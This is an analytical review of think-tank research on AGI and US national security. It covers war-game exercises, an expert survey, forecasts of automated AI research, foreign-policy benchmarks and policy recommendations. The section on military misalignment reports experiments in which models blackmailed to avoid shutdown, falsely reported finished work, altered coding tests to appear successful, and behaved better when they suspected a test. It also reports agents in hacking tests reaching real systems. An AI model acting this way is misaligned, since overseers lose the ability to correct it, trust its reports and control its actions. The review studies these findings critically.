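In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

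Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. China might miss its deadline, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

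Players disagreed mainly about China. Those who thought that falling behind was a greater danger than AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' views of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they took measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Decision-makers behave in roughly this way in Abraham and colleagues' model, where a larger gap between first and second place makes it more tempting to accelerate. The similarity suggests that the model captures how some people reason, though not that they are right about the size of the gap. Players wanted a quick way to find out whether the first-mover advantage would last.

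Players' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought was left, and so what they advised. A player who uses the term for a system that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks may take the company's announcement as news of a better product and think the government has several months to study it. Another player may think the government has only weeks, because they use the term for a system that can quickly improve itself to superhuman levels, which is one of the definitions that Smith and colleagues mention. The two could agree about every fact in the briefing and still give the president opposite advice. A real National Security Advisor could prevent some of this by banning the term and asking each official what the system will be able to do next month.

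Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Predd and colleagues say that beliefs about the advantage motivated the advice, but observing a discussion can't establish this, because someone who already wants to confront China may be more easily persuaded that a lead would be decisive. RAND could test the claim by telling a random half of the groups that experts expect the lead to last and telling the rest that experts expect it to vanish within months. If the two halves then gave different advice, the belief would be at least part of the cause.

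### What RAND has published

In October 2025, Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run, which fits the stated range. The after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and a third scenario, Viral Uplift, cover six, four and ten runs respectively. RAND has more recently put the total number of runs in the "hundreds". If that means at least 200, the three reports cover at most a tenth of them.

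Other RAND studies have used exercises as one source among several. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review to examine how business and civil society could reduce the risks of AI. RAND might have good reasons to leave many runs unpublished, such as a host who wanted privacy, but outsiders can't tell whether the published runs are typical. Girven has promised a synthesis across scenarios, which would be more useful if it included the exercises in which little of interest happened.

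In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, and in all four runs they considered international cooperation vital. The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could ruin the second week's response.

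The players' requests for better ways to trace an attack are less informative, because the scenario had withheld them. Their requests for ways to fight a rogue AI don't show that one is likely, since Smith and colleagues chose to "lean into" loss of control because the possible harm is so large. Any exercise steers its players like this, so their requests for new capabilities are best read as what they would want in the crisis that the designers wrote.

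Four runs are also too few to establish what officials in general would want. Players in the same room influence one another, so the meaningful sample size is closer to four than to 50. If only half of all possible groups would raise some topic, the chance of hearing it in all four runs would still be

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06,

or one in 16. Smith and colleagues list 19 issues, capabilities and playbooks, so one or two could have come up every time by luck.

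The players also varied a lot from run to run.

| Players in Robot Insurgency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

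Only 17 of the 50 players had the government experience listed in the table, and 11 of those were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invites a wide range of people because AGI could have varied effects. This makes sense for collecting ideas, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what a real Principals Committee would do. Some invitations went to people who had shown an interest in AI or whom RAND's AI experts recommended, so skeptics were probably scarce.

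RAND Europe's exercises come closer to testing people in office. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior government officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government has backed and funded. In the second turn, a developer releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's maker no longer helps much.

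Officials spent part of the time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's account of its own model and wanted independent experts who could evaluate it. Players in Two Moonshots wanted similar expertise, though that exercise involved another country and a very different crisis. This similarity makes the finding more believable than six runs of one scenario could, although the designers of both exercises gave a company information that the government lacked.

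In the European scenario, officials also faced a political problem, because acting against FlowGPT would require them to admit that the state had backed a dangerous product.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger sample of 119 participants over ten runs. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI was a game changer for biological weapons or just made existing efforts more effective, and about whether to restrict the models or go after the people misusing them. They gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning, which would also be useful against natural outbreaks, so the advice doesn't depend much on the scenario.

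### The survey of practitioners

IST invited 350 people to take its survey, which was open from April 30 to July 15, 2026. It found them through professional networks and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. It offered a $150 honorarium for completing the survey. Of those invited, 111 people (about 32 percent) completed it, 16 of them in an interview.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years, and some had been under secretaries or generals. They were also unusually involved with AI, with 85 percent working on its risks and opportunities professionally. The survey therefore reflects the views of national security professionals who work on AI, which may differ from those of senior diplomats and military officers who don't.

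In their foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan say they designed the sample size so that the audience was "not overly biased in either direction". Sample size can't ensure that, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Of the 350 people invited, 111 responded. If half of those invited had been worried about AI, and they had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, about 74 of the respondents, or two-thirds, would have been worried. Inviting 3,500 people under the same conditions would give the same proportion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful in their account of the method, warning that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

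The Future of Life Institute sponsored the survey and was IST's partner on it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the published results don't support the sponsor's alarm. Most respondents put the risk that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Sponsorship could still have influenced which questions IST asked or who agreed to answer them.

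The survey had more than 70 questions, some only for specialists, about AI timelines, warfare, policy, cybersecurity, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI-like systems | Median best guess of 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability of 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
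| AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave it a chance of at least 10% |
| Main threats from AI (top three choices) | Misuse by adversaries, 72%; automated disinformation, 51% |
| Largest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response, 59%; laws and regulation, 48% |
| Effect of AI on the risk of US–China escalation | Increase, 54%; reduce, 7% |
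| Speed or safety in AI development | Balanced, 38%; safety, 32%; speed, 29% |
| Arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | In favor, 61%; opposed, 10% |

IST defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". This definition is stricter than RAND Europe's, yet the median respondent expected AI to meet it in 2032, near the early end of RAND Europe's range. Respondents may have been more optimistic about the technology. They may also have answered with their own ideas of AGI in mind, as the players in Two Moonshots did, in which case they were forecasting different things.

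The answers about control are hard to interpret too. The press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In fact, 33 percent is the median probability that they gave. Fewer than half put the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 as high as 5 percent. Consider someone who answered 33 percent to the first question and 4 percent to the second. Even if every catastrophe came from a loss of control, this person would be implying that such a loss leads to one at most

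4 / 33 ≈ 12 percent

of the time. Respondents may have imagined something much milder than a takeover, such as a few programs that nobody can shut down. They may also have answered each question separately without checking whether the numbers fit together, as people often do with probabilities.

### The risk of catastrophe and AI leadership

IST's headline finding was that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The finding comes from comparing respondents' estimates of how likely such a catastrophe was by 2050 with their answers on how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. When asked about acceptable risk, 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more, and 24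 percent were too uncertain to name one.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it in a lower one. The 34 who put the risk in the same range as their limit or a higher one make up 61 percent of those 56 and 31 percent of all respondents.

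The majority also depends on the nine respondents who chose the same range for the risk and for their limit. Because the ranges were as wide as 1 to 5 percent, one of the nine could have thought the risk was 1 percent and been willing to accept 4 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in three places that most respondents put the risk above their limit, but the figures don't support this, since only 45 percent clearly did.

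Even a random sample of 56 would leave a wide margin of error. The usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 56) ≈ 0.13,

so the true share could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. IST's sample wasn't random, and the half who did not answer both questions may have had different views.

Still, 25 people with relevant expertise thought the prize did not justify the danger, slightly more than the 22 who clearly thought it did. In most fields, such a result from people who work on the risks would be alarming. But it does not show that a government should stop, because a respondent could find the risk unacceptable and still favor racing on the grounds that China would carry on alone and the danger would remain, as in the models where an accident harms both sides. IST would also have to ask what the United States should do if its rivals did not slow down.

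Respondents may have been less worried than they would be now. After the survey closed, several incidents became public in which frontier models had broken out of their test boundaries and acted against real systems. Repeating the survey, ideally with the same respondents, would show how much such events change people's minds.

### Comparing the exercises with the survey

The strongest point of agreement is that the government can't judge AI systems well enough by itself. Players in Two Moonshots and in Europe had to rely on a company's claims. When IST asked survey respondents what the national security community misunderstood about AI, they raised the same problem, complaining of too few technical experts, dependence on vendors, and no independent way to test what they were buying. These open answers are better evidence than choices from a list because the researchers did not suggest them.

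Disease surveillance was the highest priority for players in Viral Uplift, and it also ranked first among 25 survey respondents, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction. When asked which AI application would most reduce biological and chemical threats, nine of them (36 percent) chose surveillance and early warning.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were unrelated. IST drew on findings from tabletop exercises when it wrote its questions, and both institutes recruit people who already work on AI and security. Some people may have taken part in both.

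The exercise and the survey give different impressions of support for speeding up AI. Players in Two Moonshots often wanted to remove the obstacles facing American companies. In the survey, only 10 percent wanted to prioritize systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, roughly what most people imagine AGI to be. But survey respondents gave their preferences in the abstract, while players were told that China might have AGI within a year. The same official could sincerely give both answers. If so, support for caution in a calm year is weak evidence of what the government would do in a crisis, and the exercise is probably the better guide.

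The Robot Insurgency players and the survey respondents also differed on international cooperation. All four groups of players thought it vital, but respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. The players were describing what they would need, while respondents may have been judging how much cooperation to expect. A large majority of respondents still favored arms control talks on AI-enabled weapons.

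Neither exercises nor surveys can show what officials will do. Players in a two-hour exercise don't have to face voters, a budget or a president who has already decided, and survey respondents face no consequences for recommending caution. Among the respondents with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, more than in any other agency. Yet the department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The respondents may not have written the strategy, or may have left the department before its authors arrived.

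The incidents of summer 2026 allow a limited comparison with the Robot Insurgency exercise. In both, models acted outside their operators' control, but the real incidents were far smaller and the operators were known. Players in the exercise had turned to network shutdowns, counterattacks and communication with Beijing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the official response to the real incidents included a House subcommittee's request for a briefing and a demand from state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records.

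## Measurements of AI systems

Players in RAND's exercises and respondents to IST's survey wanted an independent way to check what AI companies say about their models. Researchers can already check some claims independently by giving a model a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. IFP uses such results to judge whether AI companies are close to automating their own research. CNAS uses them to assess whether models would do what military users intend, and CSIS has tested the advice that language models give in foreign-policy crises.

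A test can show whether a particular model can do a particular task under stated conditions. Using that result to predict a date for AGI or an effect on the balance of power requires further assumptions.

### The claims in "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" is the July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, IFP's report of the following month, identify three claims behind it:

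- Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research.
- Automating AI research would pose serious risks.
- Building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks.

The letter gives no specific justification for any of them. Fist and colleagues conclude that the first is uncertain but has some empirical support, and that the other two are hard to measure and rely more on qualitative arguments.

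Full automation here means that AI systems run the entire research process. This would require software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is much better for software engineering than for research taste.

### Seven months or 89 days

For software engineering, Fist and colleagues rely on METR's time horizons, which they say are doubling roughly every seven months. They cite a January update from METR (2026), which includes that figure but also a doubling time of 89 days, less than half as long.

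METR gets both figures by plotting the time horizon of each leading model against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the average doubling time for the period. If growth has sped up, a line that starts in 2019 includes slower early years that a line starting in 2024 leaves out.

METR's estimates for three models show time horizons doubling faster. The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. It doubled about 4.1 times in the 23 months between the first two models, or once every 5.6 months, and 2.4 times in the nine months between the last two, or once every 3.7 months.

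If a horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. Starting from 320 minutes, the choice of period makes a large difference:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours |

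Nineteen hours is about half a working week, and 93 hours is more than two working weeks. Fist and colleagues use the slowest of the three rates, seven months, to describe what they call "recent" models. Seven months is correct as a long-run average, but using it for recent models makes the evidence for the letter's first claim look weaker than it is.

The 89-day figure depends on fewer models, and METR publishes no margin of error for it, though it gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. The figure is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set has more long tasks, and switching to it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. The recent rate is probably a better guide to the next year than the average since 2019, but it isn't precise.

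These horizons all assume a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for most jobs that people would hand over without checking. The scale is also least certain for long tasks. METR's new set has 31 tasks that METR thinks would take a person eight hours or more, but it has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In January the set already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, still treats the trend as the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, despite the trend's flaws.

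### Anthropic's tests of AI research

Most of IFP's evidence on research itself comes from Anthropic. In one long-running experiment, the company's researchers ask models to speed up the training of an AI model. Anthropic's models now do much better at this than people given the same amount of time.

A second set of results covers coding problems that Anthropic's staff face at work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had a language model sort them into four grades, from trivial to open-ended. The open-ended problems had no clear solution or standard for success. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, solved less than 80 percent of the trivial problems in September 2025 and about 90 percent by May 2026. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models also quickly became proficient at the open-ended problems over the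 same eight months.

In the third result, models and people each proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, with five to seven days of work in each case.

The difference is striking, but it comes from one problem and two people. Equal time also doesn't mean equal cost, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. The problem had a score, so everyone involved could tell whether an idea had worked. The training-speed task has one too, because anybody can time a training run. Researchers choosing what to work on next usually have no such score, and may wait months to learn whether they chose well.

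Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction. It says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. This admission is more credible than the company's favorable results, because Anthropic sells these models and has little reason to play down their abilities. It suggests that research taste is the main obstacle to full automation, and IFP's evidence on taste is thin. The data are stronger evidence of fast progress toward automated research than of companies being close to it.

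### The forecast for 2032

Fist and colleagues also report a METR forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, which they describe as coming from a simple model based on these trends. Attributing the forecast to METR makes it sound more official than it is. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a research note by one METR staff member, Thomas Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) credits the model to "a METR researcher". Kwa also chose not to use time horizons, because he thinks they are too poorly defined to show whether growth is accelerating.

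His model describes how AI software improves while AI takes over more of the research. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software, *C* the available computing power, *L* the amount of human research labor and *f* the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Software then improves at the rate

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β).

Dividing *L* by 1 − *f* represents people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, researchers get through the rest twice as fast, and when it does 99 percent, they do so 100 times as fast. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and computing power contribute, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find sooner.

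The automated share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (*C* × *S*) grows. It approaches but never reaches 100 percent, so the forecast is not about full automation as IFP defines it.

Kwa took the parameters from other models and from asking around, and calls them educated guesses. One of them, *k*, greatly affects how long automation would take. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^*k* to get from 50 to 99 percent automation, and Kwa puts *k* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required increase ranges from about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. In his model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace held, the smaller increase would take less than three years and the larger about seven and a half.

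In the full model, the pace changes over time, and the median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032 (Kwa gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). The phrase "by 2032" omits that half of the simulations reach the threshold after the median date. Kwa could not usefully check the model against the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

He puts little weight on the exact year. His stronger claim is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a large exception, since many skeptics expect progress to stall.

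In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, almost double an earlier estimate, and describes these guesses as unstable. One reason for the increase is faster progress on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. How soon the rest of research is automated depends on whether skill at these tasks carries over to others, which can't be determined from the time-horizon trend.

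RAND Europe describes a sequence of milestones in which AI first matches people at AI research and, two steps later, at most paid cognitive work. The gap might last months or many years, so even an accurate date for automated AI research would not establish when AGI will arrive.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI already does a good part of the research, AI systems might be expected to improve faster than before. Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence of such a speed-up. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests its Mythos models started a new, higher trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

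Epoch had reported in December 2025 that progress had sped up, a finding CNAS cites. The two Epoch results are compatible if progress sped up some time ago and then continued at the faster rate. As with time horizons, whether the data show a speedup depends on the start date chosen.

Kwa's model could also explain why partial automation might hardly show up in benchmarks. He guesses that AI had automated between 25 and 50 percent of research tasks by January 2026, and his other guesses imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. All else equal, automating half the tasks multiplies the pace of software research by 2^α, an increase of 7 to 27 percent. Noise in the benchmarks could easily hide a gain of that size. At 99 percent automation, the multiplier is 100^α, or between 1.6 and 5. Epoch's result is therefore weak evidence against the letter's first claim, and it is little help in predicting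 how fast AI would improve if companies came close to full automation.

Fist and colleagues allow that full automation might only continue the present trend rather than dramatically accelerate it, because computing power is limited and each further improvement takes more research than the last.

The companies could answer some of these questions with data they already have or could collect. Fist and colleagues list useful measurements, including how often people step in on each type of task, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. These would measure how much of the research AI does, but not what a government gains when its companies' research goes faster, which depends on how well the country uses the results.

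### Whether models do what military users intend

*Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from CNAS, reviews other researchers' experiments on misalignment. CNAS treats misalignment as a different problem from ordinary unreliability. A targeting system that misses too many targets will improve as it becomes more capable, but one that has learned to aim at the wrong things will get better at finding them.

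Ordinary tests can also fail to reveal the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time, but when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the right. The agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have shown this.

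The best-known evidence on large models is an Anthropic study from June 2025. Researchers gave leading models access to email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to shut it down. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. CNAS accepts that critics had good reason to call such scenarios unrealistic, and notes that misbehavior had so far been worse in experiments than in real use. But it argues that a failure in a contrived setting still limits how much assurance a developer can give about other settings.

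In conversations that resembled real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or reported doing things it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted its answer to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered a coding test to make its work appear successful.

These results may understate the problem, because models increasingly recognize when they are in a test. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4 indicated less than 10 percent of the time that it might be in a test, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so over 80 percent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

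Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. (These rates are invented.) If it suspects a test 10 percent of the time, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of

0.90 × 10% = 9%.

If a later version suspects a test 80 percent of the time, evaluators will measure 2 percent. The new model would look more than four times as safe, although its behavior in real use had not changed.

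Military buyers have even less evidence, since CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings make misaligned behavior more likely. CNAS suspects that they do. Enemies deliberately create situations that training did not cover. Developers mostly train models to be honest and harmless, whereas military work can require secrecy, deception and force. Stories about military AI turning on its operators are also common in the text that models learn from. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and the experiments mostly used civilian settings and models from 2025 or earlier. They are better evidence for CNAS's call for realistic military test environments than for any estimate of how often a military model would misbehave.

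In 2026, AI agents in hacking tests reached systems outside the tests. Fist and colleagues cite these incidents as evidence that developers already struggle to monitor and control their models. The outside systems were real, which makes it harder to dismiss the misbehavior as a product of contrived scenarios. But the incidents don't show how often models misbehave, and agents that developers have told to hack something are not typical of AI in use.

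### Language models in foreign-policy crises

CSIS has produced some of the most direct measurements of AI models on security questions. Its Futures Lab worked with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, on a benchmark of foreign policy decisions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) is built on 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has renounced a border treaty and must choose between accepting the old border and sending troops into the disputed area. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

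CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tested seven models, all from 2024: two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. When the only options were to use force or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and the smaller Llama about 45 percent. The models tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

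These results are now out of date, and a government choosing a model today would learn very little from them. In *Hawkish AI?* (April 2025), CSIS promised to keep testing newly released models, but the conference version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds only DeepSeek V3, another model from 2024.

The same group tested newer models on nuclear questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). They used 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programs, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They asked each of eight models every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

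In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Across all the models, the share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, because some countries do rely more on nuclear threats than others.

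The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which is a more practical finding for anyone who wants to use one. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be very different.

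CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a May 2026 commentary by two of the same researchers, drew a bolder conclusion, warning about Chinese models in particular. It cited the old results for Qwen2 and a follow-up study of seven models, then under review. According to the commentary, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time in that study, and DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to favor building them. The August paper, presumably a later version of the same work, has neither result. It found no significant difference between any two models on whether to build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was against it. It also does not attribute escalation to the developers' nationality, since the least escalatory model was also Chinese. The paper is the better guide, and the commentary should not have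 based policy advice on results that were still changing.

Test design can matter as much as the choice of model. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports on a war game that also used GPT-5.2, along with two other models. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the crises. But a war game has many turns, and one threat is enough to count. If a model had a 15 percent chance of making a threat on each of 20 independent turns (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one would be

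1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Each side in a real game reacts to the other, so the turns aren't independent, but the same behavior can still produce a modest rate per question and a very high rate per crisis.

The fixed answers can also mislead. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 percent of its answers on arms control, which sounds hawkish. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. So some of the refusals may reflect the lack of an option to cooperate conditionally.

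Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether officials would threaten nuclear war more or less often than the models. They also didn't test whether a model's advice changes an official's mind. RAND could test this in its exercises by giving a model's recommendation to only half the groups.

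## The recommendations compared

Most of these institutes want the government to get better at testing and tracking AI systems. They disagree much more about what it should do with the results. Egan and colleagues note in their report that CNAS takes no institutional positions, and RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, so the table names individual authors for both. The positions for SCSP come from its January 2025 memo, and those for IFP come from the August 2026 report by Fist and colleagues. CSIS has no AGI program, so most of its column is empty.

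| Question | SCSP | CNAS authors | IFP | RAND authors | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government build or fund an AGI project? | Yes, several at once | | | Mitre: it might spur China to race | |
| How tight should export controls be? | Strict, covering source code, hardware designs and training data | Stokes: tight enough that US technology doesn't aid Chinese AI | Tighter on chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access | | |
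| Should Washington negotiate with Beijing? | | Stokes: yes, with AGI on the agenda | Yes, on risk guidelines and verification | Sytsma and Moon: prepare for an agreement that both sides can check | Two researchers: Trump and Xi should address AI escalation |
| Should it prepare to sabotage or steal a rival's AGI? | Prepare to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI used as a weapon against the US | Stokes: prepare to steal or copy it, and hold an exercise on stopping it | | Mazarr: the threat of sabotage isn't credible | |
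| What safety duties should companies bear? | Mandatory cybersecurity standards | Egan and colleagues: voluntary disclosure, with mandatory rules in reserve | Disclose how they manage risk, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Sytsma and Moon: licensing, audits and incident reports | |
| Which state capacity comes first? | A steering committee for AGI programs that reports to the president | Egan and colleagues: CAISI | CAISI, with at least $84 million a year | Frelinger and Mueller: resilience | Use of AI in defense and intelligence |

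### Moonshots, attack options and theft

SCSP asks the government to run several "moonshot" programs at once. The most concrete is a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. A general would lead it under the president's AI czar, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development. SCSP expects that using a military site would make it faster to get permits and builders, and would give agencies their own AGI applications. A steering committee would get the programs started within six months, modeled on the 1940 committee whose scientists drove the work on radar and the atomic bomb. For the longer term, SCSP wants a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans and attract private money.

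The memo argues that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country can afford more than one program, and several different programs have a better chance than one. If each of three programs had a 30 percent chance of success (an invented figure) and their fortunes were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

The programs would compete for the same chips and researchers, and all three might fail because they relied on the same kind of model. Having three programs would help only if they tried different methods, which the memo doesn't specify.

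SCSP also wants the National Security Council to draw up an "AGI attack framework", which would give the president ways to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that a rival has turned against the United States, such as systems for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and propaganda. This is narrower than deterrence by sabotage, which threatens a rival's project before it has done any harm. But the distinction is hard to maintain for a general-purpose system, because its owner could use it for hacking soon after finishing it. The memo favors international cooperation on AGI security but doesn't mention talks with Beijing. It raises but doesn't answer the question of whether to nationalize AGI development, and calls only for clear roles for government and industry.

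In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes recommends preparing to steal Chinese AGI, but he also wants diplomatic channels for talks on AI with both allies and China. He expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and thinks officials should manage it instead of choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

The two policies are less contradictory than they sound, since Washington and Moscow negotiated arms limits while spying on each other for decades. Theft is also much less dangerous than bombing. It leaves the rival's system running and narrows the gap between first and second place by giving the thief a copy. But a Chinese government expecting theft would hide and harden its laboratories, which would make any agreement from the talks harder to verify.

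Fist and colleagues also recommend that American agencies spy on Chinese AI executives, researchers and laboratory computer systems. The main purpose is to give officials early warning when Chinese work is becoming dangerous or a company is evading chip controls. The same access would be very useful for theft, and Beijing could not easily tell whether the spying was meant for warning or for theft.

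Some of Stokes's other recommendations have little to do with who gets AGI first. He recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, democracy-compatible AI products for other countries, and programs to cushion society against AGI's effects. He includes the last because he thinks AGI could weaken the country that owns it.

### Managing risk at home

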